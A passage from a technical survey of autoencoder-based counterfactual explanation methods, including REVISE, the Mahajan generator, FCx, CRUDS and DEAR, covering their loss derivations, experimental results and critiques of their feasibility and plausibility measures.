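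The most instructive result is a flaw that Joshi and colleagues point out themselves. Two of the features in the credit card data are a client's highest bill of the last six months and their most recent bill. The highest bill cannot be lower than the most recent one. For one client REVISE proposed a highest bill of 1,549 and a most recent bill of 2,060. The paper contains results for three clients, each with a linear classifier and a neural network, and four of the six counterfactuals have this contradiction (in bold):

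| Client | Original: highest / latest | REVISE, linear | REVISE, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,240 / 2,050 | 3,461 / 1,768 | **1,549 / 2,060** |
| B | 4,000 / 3,780 | 3,771 / 3,122 | **3,028 / 4,995** |
| C | 760 / 670 | **889 / 922** | **523 / 578** |

Client B's counterfactual for the neural network also has a latest payment of 6,210 but a highest payment of only 639. Actionable Recourse, which has no model of the data, produced the same kind of error for all three clients. For client A, it raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 but left the highest payment of the last six months at 110.

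The HI-VAE can break the rule even though all the original records obey it and the model was trained on thousands of records like them. It gives each bill its own log-normal distribution, and the two are independent once the code is fixed. For every code, there is therefore some probability that the highest bill will be smaller than the latest one. Training makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. The order is especially easy to reverse for clients whose latest bill is close to their highest, as it was for all three of these. C-CHVAE's decoder also multiplies separate distributions, so it has the same weakness.

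The plausibility measures might also miss the error. In a plot of highest against latest bill, client A's counterfactual lies about 360 from the line where the two are equal, while real clients whose latest bill was their highest lie exactly on it. Because the bills are in the thousands, a score based on distance to nearby records could easily rate the counterfactual as typical.

Joshi and colleagues suggest optimising the record directly, with explicit constraints on its features and the learned distribution as an additional penalty. C-CHVAE allows a simpler remedy, because it generates many candidates and can discard any that break a known rule before querying the classifier. Both approaches require someone to write the rule down first, which a learned distribution was supposed to make unnecessary.

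## Generators trained to produce the desired class directly

C-CHVAE and REVISE both run a new search for every applicant. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, instead train one network that turns a refused application into an approved one in a single pass. They also argue that a learned distribution cannot replace written rules about which changes are possible. REVISE's contradictory bills are an example of this problem.

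### A class label in the encoder and the decoder

Let $x$ be the original record, $y'$ the desired class and $x'$ the counterfactual. The encoder receives $x$ with $y'$ attached and outputs a normal distribution over codes, $Q(z|x,y')$. The decoder receives a code drawn from this distribution, again with $y'$ attached, and outputs $x'$. The prior on the codes is also normal, with a mean and variance that depend on $y'$.

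Mahajan and colleagues want to maximise $P(x'|y',x)$, the probability of the counterfactual given the original and the desired class. They bring in the code, then multiply and divide by $Q$:

$$\ln P(x'|y',x) = \ln \int Q(z|x,y')\,\frac{P(x',z|y',x)}{Q(z|x,y')}\,dz \;\ge\; \int Q(z|x,y')\,\ln \frac{P(x',z|y',x)}{Q(z|x,y')}\,dz.$$

The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Splitting $P(x',z|y',x)$ into $P(z|y',x)\,P(x'|z,y',x)$ then gives

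$$\ln P(x'|y',x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln P(x'|z,y',x)\big] - D_{KL}\big(Q(z|x,y')\,\|\,P(z|y',x)\big).$$

This has the form of the CVAE bound with $x$ and $y'$ as the condition. The bound is correct, but we have no data to compute its first term. The encoder of an ordinary CVAE takes as input the record that the decoder has to produce. Here that record is $x'$, which nobody has observed. For example, no data set pairs a refused applicant with an approved version of the same person.

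Mahajan and colleagues therefore replace that term with two quantities they can compute, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\|x-x'\|_1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Hinge}(x',y')\big] + D_{KL}\big(Q(z|x,y')\,\|\,p(z|y')\big).$$

The hinge loss uses the probabilities $s_y$ that the classifier assigns to each class:

$$\mathrm{Hinge}(x',y') = \max\Big(\max_{y\neq y'} s_y(x') - s_{y'}(x'),\; -\beta\Big).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.3$ and the classifier assigns a counterfactual scores of 0.45 for "refuse" and 0.55 for "approve". The decision has already changed, but the loss is −0.1 and can still fall. It stops falling when the gap reaches 0.3, with scores of 0.35 and 0.65. The margin $\beta$ therefore discourages counterfactuals that only just cross the boundary.

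Training reduces the hinge loss by differentiating the classifier's scores with respect to $x'$, so the method needs access to the classifier's gradients. Once trained, the network can produce a counterfactual without access to the classifier, except to check the result.

### What still pulls the output towards real data

The substitution replaces the distribution of approved applicants in the training objective with one that peaks at the refused applicant, because $-\|x-x'\|_1$ is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a Laplace density centred on $x$. Without the KL term, the objective is the same as Wachter and colleagues' objective averaged over the training set, except that training adjusts network weights instead of a single $x'$.

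If the desired class is always the opposite of the predicted one, the decoder receives the label "approved" only with codes of refused applicants, so it is never trained to reconstruct a real approved applicant under that label. The KL term does not correct this, because it keeps the codes for each desired class near that class's prior, while the decoder's output for a given code depends on the records it was trained on.

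DiCE, an open-source library of counterfactual methods, includes a version of this generator for census data that goes further and removes everyone with a high recorded income before training. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) swaps the class label at the decoder, which avoids the problem if the autoencoder has first learned to reconstruct records of both classes.

No term in the loss compares $x'$ with a real approved record, but training still encourages realism indirectly. The code has only ten coordinates and one decoder handles thousands of records, so the network probably cannot tailor an imperceptible perturbation to each input as an adversarial attack does. The distance term keeps outputs near real refused applicants, and the hinge loss passes on whatever the classifier has learned about approved ones.

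In an experiment with handwritten digits, Mahajan and colleagues trained the generator on 100 images each of the digits 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, with 3, 5, 9, 3 and 9 respectively as the desired classes. The generator therefore had to turn 4s and 8s into 9s without having seen a 9. Its IM1 score was 1.07, better than the 1.20 to 1.56 that Van Looveren and Klaise had reported for their own methods. However, a score just above 1 means that the autoencoder for the desired digit reconstructed the outputs slightly worse than the one for the original digit. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that their generator did well because it was trained on the full training data, which seems inconsistent with the 500 images they describe.

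### Plausible but not feasible

Mahajan and colleagues call a counterfactual globally feasible if it is valid, its values lie in the permitted range, and its changes obey a causal model, which describes how features influence one another. A locally feasible counterfactual must also respect a particular person's constraints, such as family ties that prevent them from moving to another city.

A counterfactual might advise an applicant to get a master's degree without getting any older. The suggested record is plausible, since many people of the applicant's age have one, but the applicant can't earn a degree in no time. An age of 300 is a different kind of mistake, because the record itself is implausible, and a model of the data can catch it.

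Unlike plausibility, which depends only on the counterfactual, feasibility depends on the change from the original to the counterfactual. A table with one row per person contains no examples of such changes, so an autoencoder trained on it can learn which records are common but not which ones a given applicant could reach.

To bring in causal knowledge, Mahajan and colleagues change the distance. A feature without known causes keeps the usual distance from its original value. For a feature $v$ with known causes, they compare the counterfactual value with the value that the causal model predicts from the counterfactual values of those causes:

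$$d_v = \big|\,x'_v - \mathbb{E}[x_v \mid \text{causes} = x'_{\text{causes}}]\,\big|.$$

Suppose people's savings average 20 per cent of their income, and an applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £6,000. If the counterfactual raises income to £45,000, the model predicts savings of £9,000. The penalty, in thousands of pounds, is then 3 if savings stay at £6,000 and zero if they rise to £9,000.

For someone who earns 30 but has saved only 2, this distance is 4 even when nothing changes. Mahajan and colleagues treat such deviations as noise that averages out over many inputs, but it cannot do so for a single applicant, so the distance favours counterfactuals that move unusual people towards typical behaviour.

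The exact causal function is rarely known, so the method also has an approximate version that penalises broken rules. For age, the penalty is $-\min(0,\, x'_{\text{age}} - x_{\text{age}})$, which equals the number of years lost if age falls and zero otherwise. For a pair of features, the method fits a straight line to the data and penalises a slope with the wrong sign.

### Tests of the causal constraints

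The baseline was CEM, an earlier method that optimises each counterfactual separately and can penalise those that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. All methods reached full or nearly full validity, so the comparison was about feasibility. It used three data sets:

- Simple-BN is synthetic, with 10,000 records. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, raise a third, $x_3$. The desired outcome becomes more likely when $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise but less likely when $x_3$ does, so the easiest counterfactual breaks the causal link. The rule is that $x_3$ must move in the same direction as the other two.
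- Sangiovese comes from a published causal model of Tuscan grape growing, with 14 features. The number of bunches must rise or fall with the number of sprouts.
- Adult contains US census records, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Age must not fall, and in a stricter version education must not fall either and more education requires a higher age.

CEM had a feasibility score of 0 on Simple-BN and about 40 per cent on the other two datasets. The constrained generators scored higher on all three, and Mahajan and colleagues concluded that data likelihood alone cannot ensure feasibility. The argument about steps between records supports this conclusion, but the experiments are weaker evidence for it than they appear from the scores.

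On the two causal-model data sets, the score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for the rule about increases and one for the rule about decreases. The score is zero if either percentage is zero, so CEM's 0 on Simple-BN does not mean that every counterfactual broke the rule. Mahajan and colleagues chose the parameters of Simple-BN by hand so that closeness and feasibility could conflict.

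They built a similar conflict into the Adult dataset by keeping low earners only if they were over 35 and high earners only if they were under 45, which left 15,691 people. Low earners in this sample tend to be older, so a method that imitates high earners will tend to make people younger, which the rule forbids. The experiment can show that likelihood may favor infeasible changes, but not how often it does so in data that wasn't selected to create this conflict.

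CEM's settings further weaken the Adult result. The parameter $\gamma$ weights the autoencoder term in CEM's objective, and Mahajan and colleagues set it to 0 when tuning on Adult. CEM's score of about 40 per cent there is therefore for a baseline with no guidance from the data distribution.

A feasibility score covers only the features in its constraint, as one example shows. The original record describes a single man of 41 with some college education, a blue-collar job and the race category "Other". Two generators trained on the age and education rule produced three counterfactuals each, and all six made him 44 to 47 years old, white, married and a white-collar worker. CEM didn't change his race or marital status, but it twice gave him a master's degree without making him older.

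### Learning feasibility from labels

Some rules are hard to write as a formula. Mahajan and colleagues therefore let the trained generator produce counterfactuals, collect a yes or no on whether each is feasible, and train it further. If $q$ is a labelled counterfactual and $o$ is its label (1 for feasible, 0 for infeasible), they add the penalty

$$\big(o - e^{-\|q - x'\|^2}\big)^2.$$

The exponential is 1 when the new output equals $q$ and approaches 0 as the output moves away from $q$. A positive label therefore attracts the output to $q$, and a negative label repels it.

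With 100 labels, nearly 80 per cent of the counterfactuals on Adult satisfied the age rule, and validity and closeness hardly changed as the number of labels rose from 25 to 100. However, a program produced the labels by applying the rule, whereas people would disagree and make mistakes. A negative label also doesn't show which feature broke the rule, so rules with several features would probably need many more labels. For the main comparison, Mahajan and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals for each example in a tenth of the training set, which required about 12,500 labels on Adult.

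On the Adult dataset with the age rule, the feedback-trained generator's counterfactuals were more feasible than CEM's but less plausible, as measured by IM1.

### One attempt per applicant

A later test in *CounterNet* (2021) did not reproduce the full validity found in these experiments. It compared the basic generator with C-CHVAE on six data sets, each with a neural network as the classifier.

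| Data set | Mahajan generator | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 66.4% | 100% |
| Student | 49.1% | 100% |
| Titanic | 37.6% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| HELOC | 100% | 100% |
| OULAD (online students) | 100% | 100% |

C-CHVAE keeps sampling until the classifier predicts the desired class, whereas a single-pass generator makes only one attempt. *CounterNet* attributes low validity among the older methods to data with many categorical features. This explanation fits the Adult, Student and Titanic datasets but not Breast Cancer, whose 30 features are all continuous.

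Some of the valid results were fragile too. After the researchers reversed all changes smaller than a low threshold in continuous features, the generator's validity on Adult fell to 34.8 per cent.

The speed advantage over C-CHVAE was also modest in most cases. On Adult, the generator took 1.7 milliseconds per counterfactual and C-CHVAE took 3.3. The gap was large only on Breast Cancer, where C-CHVAE's search often failed and it took 434 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 for the generator. Amortised generation saves far more time compared with the three methods that optimise each record separately, which took between 1.4 and 4.7 seconds on Adult.

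### Replacing the classifier's gradient with a critic

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) extended one-pass generation to images, time series and tables with mixed data types, but training still needed the classifier's gradient. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) removed that requirement by using reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error with a numerical reward. The reward is 1 if the classifier gives the desired label and 0 if not.

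They first train an ordinary autoencoder on the data and then keep it fixed. A second network, the actor, receives the code of the original record, its predicted class, the desired class and a list of the user's limits, and outputs a new code. The reward has no useful derivative, so a third network, the critic, learns to predict it. The critic is differentiable, and the actor can follow its gradient instead of the classifier's. Each training step works as follows:

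1. Take a batch of real records, and choose a random desired class and random limits for each.
2. Let the actor propose new codes, and add a little random noise so that it explores.
3. Decode the codes, force the results to respect the limits, and ask the classifier for their labels.
4. Store the attempts with their rewards.
5. Adjust the critic on a sample of stored attempts, so that its predictions get closer to the actual rewards.
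6. Adjust the actor so that the critic predicts a higher reward, with penalties for distance from the original and for inconsistency.

The inconsistency penalty is $\|z' - \mathrm{enc}(x')\|^2$, where $z'$ is the proposed code and $x'$ is the finished record. If encoding $x'$ does not recover $z'$, the record is probably unlike the autoencoder's training data.

Step 3 enforces the limits exactly. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60 and an applicant accepts a counterfactual up to five years older but no younger, the actor receives 0 for the allowed decrease and 0.1 for the allowed increase, as fractions of the range. Step 3 clips the age to the allowed interval before the record goes to the classifier. These limits apply to one feature at a time, so they cannot encode the fact that a degree takes years to earn. But step 3 does not have to be differentiable, so a program could enforce such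 a rule there.

Samoilescu and colleagues tested their method on five kinds of classifier, including decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, which combines many small trees. Its average validity was 98.6 per cent on Adult, 99.2 on a breast cancer data set with categorical features, 98.3 on Portuguese bank marketing records and 99.2 on spam emails. On Covertype, which has seven classes of forest, validity averaged 86.8 per cent and varied widely. A version of DiCE that changes features at random had slightly higher validity on all five data sets, but its changes to numerical features on Adult were about nine times as large.

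This is amortised generation from query access alone, but it needs many queries during training, before it can produce any explanations. Training ran for 100,000 steps with batches of 128, so the classifier had to label about 12.8 million generated records. At 10,000 queries per explanation, C-CHVAE would use the same number to produce explanations for 1,280 applicants. The approach suits an organisation that explains its own model to many customers, but is poorly suited to an outsider investigating a single refusal.

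Samoilescu and colleagues measured plausibility with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the training records that the classifier puts in the desired class (lower is better). They also trained a version without the autoencoder, in which the actor edits the features directly. The autoencoder improved the score in seven of ten combinations of data set and class, though the results varied a lot between runs. For the high-income class on Adult, the score was worse with the autoencoder (0.043) than without it (0.034). Another baseline, which returns the nearest real record with the desired prediction, scored 0.013.

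On the breast cancer and spam data, however, those real records scored worse than the generated ones. The nearest members of a class are unrepresentative of it, and this measure gives worse scores to an unrepresentative group even when every record in it is real. The measure therefore does not test whether an individual counterfactual is plausible.

### FCx: more terms in the loss

*FCx* builds on the Mahajan generator and again requires access to the classifier's gradients. *A Framework for Feasible Counterfactual Exploration incorporating Causality, Sparsity and Density* (Markou, Tomaras and colleagues, 2024) had already extended that generator with a penalty on the number of changed features. FCx's seven-term loss keeps the distance, hinge and KL terms, although the KL term now pulls the codes for both classes towards the same standard normal distribution. It adds penalties for broken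 rules, the number of changes, departures from an automatically discovered causal graph, and a high local outlier factor.

The causal graph comes from the PC algorithm, which tests which features remain related once others are held fixed. If $E$ is the set of feature pairs that the graph connects directly, the penalty is

$$\lambda_{1}\sum_{(p,q)\notin E} \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)^2 \;+\; \lambda_{2}\sum_{(p,q)\in E} \max\big(0,\ \theta - \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)\big)^2.$$

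Its first sum penalises covariance between unconnected features, and its second penalises covariance below $\theta$ between connected ones. As written, both sums can conflict with a correct causal graph. If education influences occupation and occupation influences working hours, education and hours will usually be correlated without a direct connection, and the first sum penalises that correlation. With a positive $\theta$, the second sum penalises every negative relationship between connected features, such as the one between existing debt and the size of a new loan.

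The outlier term does not measure plausibility in the usual sense either. According to humancompatible.explain's documentation, *FCX Unary Constraint Training (Adult)*, the program computes it among the latent codes of one training batch. The evaluation in *FCx* likewise compares counterfactuals with other counterfactuals. If a generator placed all its outputs in one evenly spread cloud far from any real person, their LOF would still be about 1. The training batches come from a subset, presumably the people with the undesired outcome, so FCx, like the Mahajan generator, seems never to compare its output with real members of the desired class.

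The experiments used Adult, a larger census data set (KDD-Census), law school records and Folktables, a modern replacement for Adult with about 900,000 people. For the census data, the simple rule is that age must not fall, and the paired rule links age to education. For law students, the rules concern the admission test score and the tier of the school. FCx reached 100 per cent validity throughout, and its counterfactuals obeyed the rules more often than those of the Mahajan generator, which the researchers trained on the same rules.

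| Data set | Rule | Mahajan generator | FCx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | simple | 65.4% | 74.9% |
| Adult | paired | 70.4% | 82.9% |
| KDD-Census | simple | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| KDD-Census | paired | 74.4% | 90.8% |
| Law School | simple | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| Law School | paired | 75.5% | 94.6% |
| Folktables | simple | 81.3% | 91.0% |
| Folktables | paired | 68.0% | 84.3% |

Differences of a few points should be interpreted with caution. Markou and colleagues had measured 73.2 per cent for the Mahajan generator on Adult's paired rule, and C-CHVAE's score for the simple rule on Adult rose from 32.5 per cent in their paper to 48.0 in *FCx*. Variation of that size is too small to explain the gains of 16 to 19 points on the paired rule outside Adult.

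On Folktables, much of the gain came from the causal penalty, which raised feasibility from 71.2 to 84.3 per cent. On Adult it added only two points. So the penalty can help despite its crude form, perhaps because the written rules concern features that the graph connects. The outlier term raised training time on Adult from about 3 to over 40 seconds per pass through the data, and still left outliers on the larger data sets. On Folktables, the two versions of FCx produced 80 and 64 outliers, while REVISE and C-CHVAE produced none.

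The paired rule also permits some strange advice. Markou and colleagues present as a success a counterfactual in which a 38-year-old with a high school education becomes a 43-year-old with a doctorate. The rule requires age to rise with education but does not specify by how much. As stated in *FCx*, it also places no condition on age if education falls. C-CHVAE scored slightly higher on Adult's paired rule than on the simple one. If both scores come from the same counterfactuals, the paired rule cannot also prohibit any drop in education.

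A quarter of the counterfactuals *FCx* generated on Adult broke the rule that age must not fall, although its abstract promises guaranteed feasibility. A penalty makes violations less frequent but cannot rule them out. The clipping step of Samoilescu and colleagues would always enforce this rule, but some of the clipped records might no longer get the desired decision.

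## CRUDS and DEAR: separating what drives the decision from the rest

When a generator switches the class label, every feature of the decoded record can change. This is how the Mahajan generator changed a man's race and marital status along with his occupation. CRUDS and DEAR are meant to limit these changes by splitting the decoder's input in two. CRUDS separates the part of the latent code that predicts the label from the rest and replaces only that part. DEAR separates a feature that the person can act on from everything else and predicts how the other features will change in response.

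### A latent code in two parts

CRUDS relies on the conditional subspace VAE (CSVAE), which Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, devised for editing photographs of faces. An ordinary CVAE receives a label such as "glasses" as a single number, which leaves no room for different kinds of glasses. The CSVAE gives the label a small latent code of its own, $w$, alongside the general code $z$. The prior for $w$ depends on the label $y$, and the prior for $z$ does not:

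$$p(w|y) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \sigma_y^2 I), \qquad p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_z^2 I).$$

The decoder receives $w$ and $z$ but never the label itself. Training maximises a lower bound with one divergence for each code:

$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x,y) \ge\; & \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x|w,z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(w|x,y)\,\|\,p(w|y)\big) \\ & - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \log p(y).\end{aligned}$$

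The bound assumes that $z$ is unrelated to the label but does not enforce this. An applicant's income could end up in $z$, where it helps reconstruction just as much as in $w$. Klys and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the mutual information between the label and $z$,

$$I(y;z) = H(y) - H(y|z),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(y|z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known. Suppose half of all applicants get approval, so that $H(y) = \ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If $z$ allows a prediction that is right 90 per cent of the time for every applicant, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33 nats and the mutual information is 0.37. It is zero if $z$ allows nothing better than a coin toss.

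Nobody can compute $H(y|z)$ exactly, so a second network learns to predict the label from $z$, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make those predictions as uncertain as possible. This penalty removes label information from $z$, but no term removes irrelevant information from $w$. Only the small size of $w$ and its divergence term limit what it contains.

Klys and colleagues tested the model by switching labels and using a separate classifier to check whether the new image showed the intended attribute. The classifier detected the intended facial expression in 76.2 per cent of cases, against 63.0 per cent with an ordinary CVAE, and the intended facial hair in 97.8 per cent, against 88.9 per cent. Adding the penalty to a CVAE without giving the label its own code brought no improvement (62.3 and 88.0 per cent). They did not test the separate code without the penalty, so the effect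 of the code alone is unknown.

The CSVAE also altered the original images more than the CVAE did, with a mean squared change of 28.2 against 18.3, although its results were closer to real photographs of the same person with the intended expression.

### The four steps of CRUDS

Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *CRUDS*, turned this model into a method for advising people after an unfavourable decision:

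1. Train a CSVAE on labelled records.
2. Encode the refused applicant's record and draw several codes $z$ from the resulting distribution. Pair each with a $w$ drawn from the prior for approved applicants, and decode the pairs.
3. Discard any result that breaks a known causal rule or one of the applicant's own limits.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts how probable each remaining counterfactual is, and turn its branches into a list of options, with the most probable first.

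In the South German Credit data, one applicant applied for 7,297 marks over 60 months. In the CRUDS counterfactual, the applicant borrows 5,738 marks over 48 months and builds up both the current account and savings. In the REVISE counterfactual, the applicant borrows slightly more and is a year younger.

Step 2 discards the applicant's own $w$, so two refused applicants with the same $z$ get the same range of suggestions, even if one only just missed approval and the other was far from it. The procedure does not favour small changes. The experiments on real data also limited the variety of suggestions by using a one-dimensional $w$. For a fixed $z$, all the suggestions lie along a single curve, apart from the decoder's random noise.

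CRUDS needs a labelled data set but no access to the classifier, not even query access. In the credit card data, the label records whether a client defaulted, so the suggestions would be the same whatever the classifier had learned, as with a CVAE trained on historical outcomes. Someone with query access could instead label the records with the classifier's decisions before training. Checking validity would also require query access.

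### What CRUDS preserved

Downs and colleagues compared CRUDS with REVISE and with two variants, called p-CRUDS, that move $w$ gradually by gradient ascent. The first stops when $w$ becomes more probable under the prior for the desired class than under the other prior. The second stops when the classifier's decision changes. CRUDS achieved 100 per cent validity on every data set except one with a hidden cause, where it achieved 90 per cent.

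The table gives the total percentile shift and a score for obeying causal rules, where 1 is best. The wine data had no such rules.

| Data set | Measure | REVISE | p-CRUDS 1 | p-CRUDS 2 | CRUDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | Shift | 237 | 272 | 268 | 354 |
| Credit card default | Rules | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Wine quality | Shift | 133 | 144 | 131 | 226 |
| Income and savings | Shift | 47 | 78 | 45 | 77 |
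| Income and savings | Rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, with hidden cause | Shift | 21 | 39 | 32 | 60 |
| Same, with hidden cause | Rules | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

One rule for the credit card data is that the highest bill cannot be lower than the latest one, which REVISE violated in its published examples. A similar rule covers payments. Education must not fall, age must not fall by much, and the number of months overdue can drop only if age rises.

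CRUDS's perfect score is probably due in large part to step 3, which removes counterfactuals that break the rules. The p-CRUDS variants use the same kind of autoencoder without this filter and scored 0.81 and 0.82. Both still did better than REVISE, so the divided code may help somewhat by itself.

One published example also seems inconsistent with the perfect score, because CRUDS reduces a 53-year-old client's total months overdue from 11 to 0 but leaves the age at 53. The values appear to be rounded, so the age may have risen by a few months, which would satisfy the rule as written.

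In the synthetic income data, savings are about 30 per cent of income, plus noise. CRUDS raised one person's income from 67,522 to 102,481 and their savings from 21,028 to 30,689, which keeps savings at about 30 per cent of income. REVISE also kept this ratio, with a smaller change.

The version with a hidden cause adds a credit score that neither the autoencoder nor the classifier receives. A high credit score makes approval more likely and is associated with lower savings, so approved applicants tend to have less saved, although saving more improves the chance of approval. For a person with an income of 60,000 and savings of −1,446, CRUDS proposed an income of 104,435 and savings of −17,155. Even when the separation works as intended, it can produce bad advice, because $w$ contains whatever correlates with approval, including things that do not cause it.

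Downs and colleagues also argue that their counterfactuals stay within the data distribution, whereas a gradient search can stop in an empty gap just past the decision boundary or get stuck at the edge of the data. They illustrate this with three two-dimensional problems in which they gave both autoencoders the true parameters of the data. The illustrations therefore show a weakness of gradient search, but they do not test whether training can separate what drives the decision from the rest. For the real data, they report no plausibility measure such as the local outlier factor.

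### Does the separation hold?

If $z$ still contains an applicant's debt, CRUDS keeps that debt when it draws a new $w$. The decoder may then combine an approved person's income with a refused person's debt, and the classifier may refuse the resulting record, or the record may resemble no real borrower. If $w$ contains irrelevant information, such as a person's occupation, a new draw changes it unnecessarily, and the penalty does not prevent this.

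To check the credit card model, Downs and colleagues plotted each coordinate of $z$ separately for the two classes and found that the distributions overlapped closely. This is some evidence that $z$ does not encode the label, but coordinates can still reveal the label jointly. For example, two coordinates could have the same sign for every approved applicant and opposite signs for every refused one. Each coordinate alone could look identical in both classes, yet the pair would reveal the label. The network that predicts labels from $z$ could detect such a pattern, but the paper does not report the network's accuracy.

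Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) provide outside evidence in *DISSECT*. They trained a CSVAE on a classifier's predictions as a baseline for their own image generator, also called DISSECT, which uses the classifier's gradients in training and produces several distinct series of counterfactuals for each image. They used three image classifiers: one for a red object or a cyan floor in synthetic scenes (3D Shapes), one for melanoma in synthetic skin images (SynthDerm), and one for smiles in photographs of celebrities (CelebA). They deliberately biased the smile classifier by training it on data in which everyone smiling had blond hair or a fringe.

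| Measure | Model | 3D Shapes | SynthDerm | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of intended and actual score | CSVAE | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| | DISSECT | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of a detector of generated images | CSVAE | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |
| | DISSECT | 49.3% | 50.0% | 49.2% |

If $w$ held the information behind the classifier's decisions and the decoder used it, moving through $w$ should change those decisions, but on CelebA the correlation was zero. A separately trained detector also recognised every CSVAE image on two of the data sets, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The counterfactuals were also unstable. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues added slight noise to a CelebA photograph, the CSVAE's counterfactual changed about 40 times as much as DISSECT's in mean squared difference.

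The way they moved through the latent space may have contributed to this poor result. They varied one coordinate at a time from −2 to 2, a range that suits a standard normal prior. In the original CSVAE, the prior for one of the two classes is centred on 3 in both coordinates, so with those settings the sweep would stop before reaching the centre. Klys and colleagues instead moved straight to the average $w$ of the target class, and CRUDS draws from that class's prior. The experiment also did not measure how much label information remained in $z$, so we cannot tell whether the separation failed or the decoder made little use of $w$. It does show that training on the classifier's own predictions does not guarantee counterfactuals that change its decision.

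### DEAR: one action and its consequences

In CRUDS, the applicant cannot choose which features $w$ controls. DEAR, introduced by Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022) in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, starts from a feature that the person acts on, such as income. It conditions an autoencoder on this feature, whereas C-CHVAE conditions on the features that must stay fixed. DEAR's autoencoder has no prior on its codes, so it is not variational.

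Let $x_s$ be the chosen feature, $v$ the code for the rest of the record and $g$ the decoder. If the person changes $x_s$ by $\Delta$, the counterfactual is

$$x' = g(v,\, x_s + \Delta).$$

The code $v$ stays fixed, so any change in the other features comes from the decoder's response to the new $x_s$. For a small $\Delta$ and a well-separated $v$, the squared distance from the original divides into a direct and an indirect part:

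$$\|x'-x\|^2 \approx \underbrace{\Delta^2 \left(\frac{\partial g_s}{\partial x_s}\right)^2}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\Delta^2 \sum_{j \ne s} \left(\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_s}\right)^2}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

Suppose income rises by 2 standard deviations, and savings rise by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of income. The direct cost is 4 and the indirect cost is 1, for a total of 5. A method that treats features as independent would count only the direct cost.

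Two devices are meant to keep the parts separate. A shortcut in the decoder adds the input $x_s$ to the output for the same feature, so that a change in the input income changes the output income by almost the same amount. A penalty pushes the mixed second derivatives $\partial^2 g_j / \partial v_k\, \partial x_s$ towards zero, so that the effect of income on another feature does not depend on $v$.

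Pawelczyk and colleagues want $v$ to be independent of $x_s$, but the penalty does not ensure this. Suppose $v$ is a copy of income and the decoder computes savings as $0.2v$. The mixed derivative is zero, even though income determines $v$. When DEAR raises income and holds $v$ fixed, savings stay at the level of a low earner. The near-zero derivatives reported after training therefore cannot rule out this failure.

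They find indirect costs above zero, which suggests other features respond. But they measure these costs as the distance between the original features and the decoded ones, so reconstruction error alone would give a positive value.

The penalty also restricts what the decoder can learn. If the mixed derivatives are zero everywhere, each output has the form $a_j(v) + b_j(x_s)$. Any two people whose incomes rise from £30,000 to £45,000 then get the same predicted change in savings, whatever their age or debts.

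To find $\Delta$, DEAR follows the gradient of a loss that combines the classifier's score with the distance from the original, and stops when the decision changes. It therefore requires gradient access. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive an approximate solution for a single feature,

$$\Delta \approx \frac{m\,a}{\lambda + a^2}, \qquad a = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_s},$$

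where $m$ is the missing score and $\lambda$ is the weight on distance. Suppose an applicant is 1 point short, and each unit of income adds 0.4 directly and another 0.1 through higher savings. Then $a = 0.5$, and with a negligible $\lambda$ income has to rise by 2 units. Without the effect of savings it would have to rise by 2.5. This suggests choosing a feature whose consequences also help.

### DEAR against C-CHVAE and REVISE

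The experiments used the Adult, Give Me Some Credit and COMPAS datasets; COMPAS contains criminal records for predicting reoffending. DEAR's median sum of absolute changes was usually lower than that of the other autoencoder methods, by up to about half. The table gives validity and the share of each counterfactual's nearest neighbours that the classifier puts in the desired class.

| Data set | Classifier | Validity: REVISE | C-CHVAE | DEAR | Neighbours: REVISE | C-CHVAE | DEAR |
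|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | logistic | 0.35 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Adult | neural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | logistic | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS | neural | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | logistic | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | neural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

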